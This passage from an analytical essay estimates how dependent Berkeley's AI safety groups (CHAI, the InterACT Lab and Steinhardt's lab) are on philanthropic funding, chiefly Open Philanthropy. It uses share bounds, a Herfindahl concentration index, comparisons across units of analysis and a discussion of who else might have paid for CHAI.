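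Spreading grants over their terms can also create false jumps. The launch grant's five years ran to July 2021, but the renewal dates from January of that year, so the two overlap by seven months. As a result, CHAI's estimated income from its university grants rises from $1.2 million in 2020 to $3.1 million in 2021, then falls to $2.4 million in 2022. The center may well have spent the old grant before the new one, with no peak in spending. An analyst with the university's expenditure records could use those instead.

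The renewal's term also ends in December 2025. A calculation for 2026 would show a sharp drop in CHAI's philanthropic funding unless the analyst found a further renewal or learned that some of the money was still unspent.

### Adding the other funders

CHAI names four sponsors on its website: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity) and CITRIS, a University of California research institute. It gives no amounts or dates. But Open Philanthropy's 2016 entry lists the other money Russell had at the time for research and students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from Leverhulme over ten years.

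Only the Leverhulme money is likely to have lasted until 2025. Spread evenly, it comes to $150,000 a year. Russell may have spent it on work outside CHAI, but the estimate includes it.

Some donors are missing from CHAI's list. The EA Forum page reports nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, both by June 2022. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $48,000 for CHAI to hire research engineers, but this is probably part of the $120,000, so adding it would risk double-counting. None of these grants has a term that reaches 2025.

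The three donors on the Forum page gave about $18.0 million in total, 95% of it from Open Philanthropy. Including the three other funders from the 2016 entry lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 85%. Both percentages are cumulative and leave out any government grants that CHAI's professors won after 2016, so neither is a good measure of CHAI's dependence in a particular year.

Public awards are the hardest to add. NSF's *CAREER* award for a theory of deep learning gives a Berkeley researcher $582,958, or about $117,000 a year over the usual five years. The project aims partly to make AI systems more reliable, so it might count as safety research under a broad definition, but it belongs in this estimate only if the researcher works in one of the three groups. NSF's *Anca Dragan* records a 2017 honour for Dragan's work on robots that cooperate with people but gives no amount. The three groups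 almost certainly have some government money, but it has to count as undisclosed without a dated amount matched to one of them.

### Bounds on philanthropy's share

Let P be the known philanthropic money for the year, K the known total from all outside sources (including P), and U the undisclosed money. The true total is K + U. As in the count of professors, the minimum assumes that none of the unknown part is philanthropic and the maximum that all of it is. Philanthropy's share therefore lies between

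P / (K + U) and (P + U) / (K + U)

The analyst knows how many professors are unknown but not how many dollars are missing, so has to assume a value for U and should try several.

In this example P is $3.50 million, made up of $3.35 million from Open Philanthropy and $150,000 from Leverhulme. Since no public award has been matched to the groups, K is also $3.50 million.

Three values of U cover most of the plausible range. The low value is $1 million, based on the two labs each having $500,000 of other money and CHAI having none. The high value is $6 million, based on CHAI having reached the $7 million a year that Russell thought in 2016 it might eventually spend, and on the two labs having about $1.5 million of other money between them. The middle value, $3 million, is a guess.

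| Undisclosed money (assumed) | Total outside money | Philanthropy's share | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4.5 million | 78% to 100% | 74% to 97% |
| $3 million | $6.5 million | 54% to 100% | 52% to 98% |
| $6 million | $9.5 million | 37% to 100% | 35% to 98% |

The maximum for philanthropy is 100% in every row because all the known money is philanthropic. Only identifying government or company money can lower it. Suppose a search of federal databases found $1 million of grants to the three groups that had been part of the $3 million of undisclosed money. K would rise to $4.5 million and U would fall to $2 million. The minimum would stay at 54%, but the maximum would drop to 85%. An afternoon spent searching government awards would therefore improve this estimate more than finding another foundation grant, which could only raise the minimum.

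Philanthropy's minimum share falls below half only if the undisclosed money exceeds $3.5 million. That is possible, but would probably require CHAI to be much of the way to its $7 million budget, which was a goal rather than a forecast. Philanthropy therefore probably supplied more than half of the three groups' outside money in 2025, though a couple of large federal grants could make this estimate wrong.

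The guess about how long the InterACT Lab's grants lasted matters much less. The minimum in the middle row would be 56% if they lasted one year instead of two, and 53% if they lasted three. Including the university's own spending makes a bigger difference. If Berkeley paid a third of the full cost, as in the invented lab in the first section, the minimum would fall from 54% to 36%.

The $575,030 for Steinhardt's computing is cash. Any free machine time or model access from a company would be part of U.

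### Concentration and the effective number of funders

To measure concentration, the analyst squares each funder's share of the total and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Economists use the same formula, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. A lab with a single funder has an H of 1. With four equal funders, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of funders. It is 4 for the lab with four equal funders, and 2.3 for a lab with three funders that provide 60%, 20% and 20% of its funding. Squaring gives large funders extra weight, so a dozen tiny grants barely change the result.

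Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures count as one funder here. The money that came through BERI is also included in Open Philanthropy's total, because it was for the InterACT Lab from the start and BERI didn't choose the recipient.

H is again a range because the source of some money is undisclosed. It is highest if all of that money came from Open Philanthropy, the largest known funder, and lowest if it came from very many small donors, whose squared shares are close to zero.

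| Undisclosed money (assumed) | H | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.56 to 0.94 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| $3 million | 0.27 to 0.95 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| $6 million | 0.12 to 0.97 | 1.0 to 8.0 |

The high numbers of funders are unrealistic because research groups don't run on thousands of tiny grants. If the $3 million of undisclosed money came from three new funders giving $1 million each, the effective number of funders would be about three. If the undisclosed amount is $1 million, the effective number is below two regardless of where the money came from.

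This combined figure can also hide differences between the groups. For example, CHAI might have one funder and Steinhardt's lab five. If Open Philanthropy stopped its grants, CHAI couldn't use the lab's other funding to replace them.

### Professor, center or campus

The choice of unit affects the result more than any assumption above. The next table shows, for four units, the minimum share that came from Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2025.

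| Unit | From Open Philanthropy's AI grants | Total | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's lab | $0.58 million | $1.1 million (assumed) | 52% |
| CHAI | $2.39 million | $7 million (Russell's 2016 estimate of a full budget) | 34% |
| The three groups | $3.35 million | $6.5 million (assumed) | 52% |
| The whole campus | $3.32 million | $1,127 million (research spending, fiscal 2024) | 0.3% |

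The total for Steinhardt's lab is the computing grant plus $540,000, the cost of the students, postdoc, summer salary and travel in the invented lab. CHAI's share is low because the table uses the largest plausible budget. With a budget of $3 million a year, the share would be 80%.

The campus total comes from the HERD survey by NCSES, and Open Philanthropy's AI grants are a tiny share of it. Nonprofits of every kind paid for 10% of Berkeley's research, or 22% if the "all other sources" category, which includes gifts, is counted as philanthropy. The federal government paid for 46%. Berkeley as a whole hardly depends on Open Philanthropy, although a doctoral student at CHAI can depend on it heavily.

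The campus total is also changing. The University of California's *UC FY 2025 Awards Briefing* reports that Berkeley's federal awards rose 39% in the year to June 2025, even though they were 28% lower in the last quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier. Awards aren't the same as spending, but changes that large will eventually affect the denominator.

Funding is harder to assign to smaller units. Dragan runs the InterACT Lab and was a founding co-investigator of CHAI, so a CHAI grant may pay for a student whom both groups count. The 2017 gifts covered two professors, who each planned to spend about 20% of their time on the project, and four graduate students who would help them. To estimate a figure for Dragan alone, an analyst would have to split the money, probably in half, and the result would cover only about a fifth of her working time.

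CHAI also extends beyond the Berkeley campus. Its founding collaborators included two professors at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. If Berkeley passed part of a grant to them, counting the full grant would give the right income for CHAI but overstate Berkeley's.

The best unit for measuring dependence is usually the smallest group that shares a budget, because that group has to decide whom to keep when a grant ends. This may be the whole center for CHAI and is probably the lab for Steinhardt. The campus figure is useful for judging whether the university could replace a group's lost funding. Berkeley spent $259 million of its own funds on research in fiscal 2024, and replacing the $3.32 million would take 1.3% of that, though the university might not choose to do so.

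### Who else might have paid for CHAI

None of these calculations measures how replaceable the funding was. Open Philanthropy's 2016 entry on the launch grant is unusually helpful here because it describes the alternatives at the time.

Russell estimated that the center, if fully funded, could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, which was 56% to 74% of the estimated first-year spending but 16% of the later annual amount. Most of Russell's other funding was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell wouldn't announce a center of this kind without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder that would consider providing it in the near future.

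One possible exception was a large NSF grant that Russell had applied for, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or $700,000 to $1 million a year. That would have replaced 63% to 90% of Open Philanthropy's annual payment. But the competition was strong, and NSF wasn't expected to decide until months after the final deadline in January 2017, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait. Assuming Russell had a 10% chance of winning, the expected replacement was only 6% to 9% of the payment. CHAI doesn't list NSF among its sponsors, which suggests that the application failed.

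Open Philanthropy had some reason to think its own grant was essential, and "we are not aware of other potential funders" is weaker than a finding that none existed. Still, its account is better evidence than a grantee's recollection years later. Open Philanthropy wrote it around the time of the decision and named a competing application, and Berkeley staff reviewed the text before publication. The evidence is fairly convincing that CHAI would have started later or smaller without the grant.

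Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Spread evenly, the launch grant would cover only $1.11 million a year. So unless CHAI spent the grant early or Open Philanthropy planned to add more, the forecast implied a decent chance that CHAI would get about $900,000 a year from other sources.

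The evidence is ten years old. In 2016 a professor couldn't apply to Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, the Alignment Project or AI Forge. CHAI might be able to replace more of its funding today, although its needs have also grown. The 2021 renewal paid more than twice as much per year as the launch grant, and few of the newer programmes make five-year commitments of that size.

The InterACT Lab may have better prospects of government funding than CHAI. NSF honoured Dragan for models that help robots "coordinate and interact with humans collaboratively", which is close to Open Philanthropy's description of the lab's work, so a government robotics programme could plausibly fund much of it. Steinhardt's computing grant may be harder to replace, since other agencies might pay for students more readily than for $2.6 million of machine time.

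### Why Berkeley isn't typical

Berkeley has much more philanthropic AI safety money than an ordinary university. *The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)*, a page on the donation site Every.org, describes CHAI, which is at Berkeley, as one of the few academic centers that work solely on the safety of advanced AI. Most professors in the field run a small lab inside a computer science department and combine safety with other subjects, so they can apply to more funders.

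Russell was also an unusual grantee. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on these risks. It wanted a well-funded center at a major university to help establish the field, and it believed that successful efforts to build fields had often included funding new academic centers. A funder with that strategy will put a lot of money into a few prominent places, so the Berkeley grants are better evidence of where Open Philanthropy chose to concentrate its funding than of what a typical lab receives.

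The three groups' $3.35 million for 2025 is equal to 3% of everything that NCSES says nonprofits spent on computer science research at American universities in fiscal 2024. If 30 other universities had received the same amount for safety alone, nonprofits would have had almost nothing left for the rest of computer science. (The comparison is rough, because some of the Berkeley money was in gifts.)

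Berkeley researchers can also use the services of BERI, which was working with CHAI by 2017. A lab elsewhere might get the same services, but it would be less likely to have had them for as long or on the same scale.

Choosing Berkeley as the example adds another bias. Berkeley is easy to study because Open Philanthropy gave it so much money and therefore published so much about its grants there. A search that starts from a philanthropic funder's list would miss a professor with a $400,000 federal grant and no foundation money. To estimate dependence across the field, researchers would need to draw safety professors at random from a list that didn't come from funders, then repeat the matching and spreading for each one. To estimate philanthropy's share of the field's money, they would also need to weight each lab by its spending, since CHAI alone could spend more than several ordinary labs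 combined.
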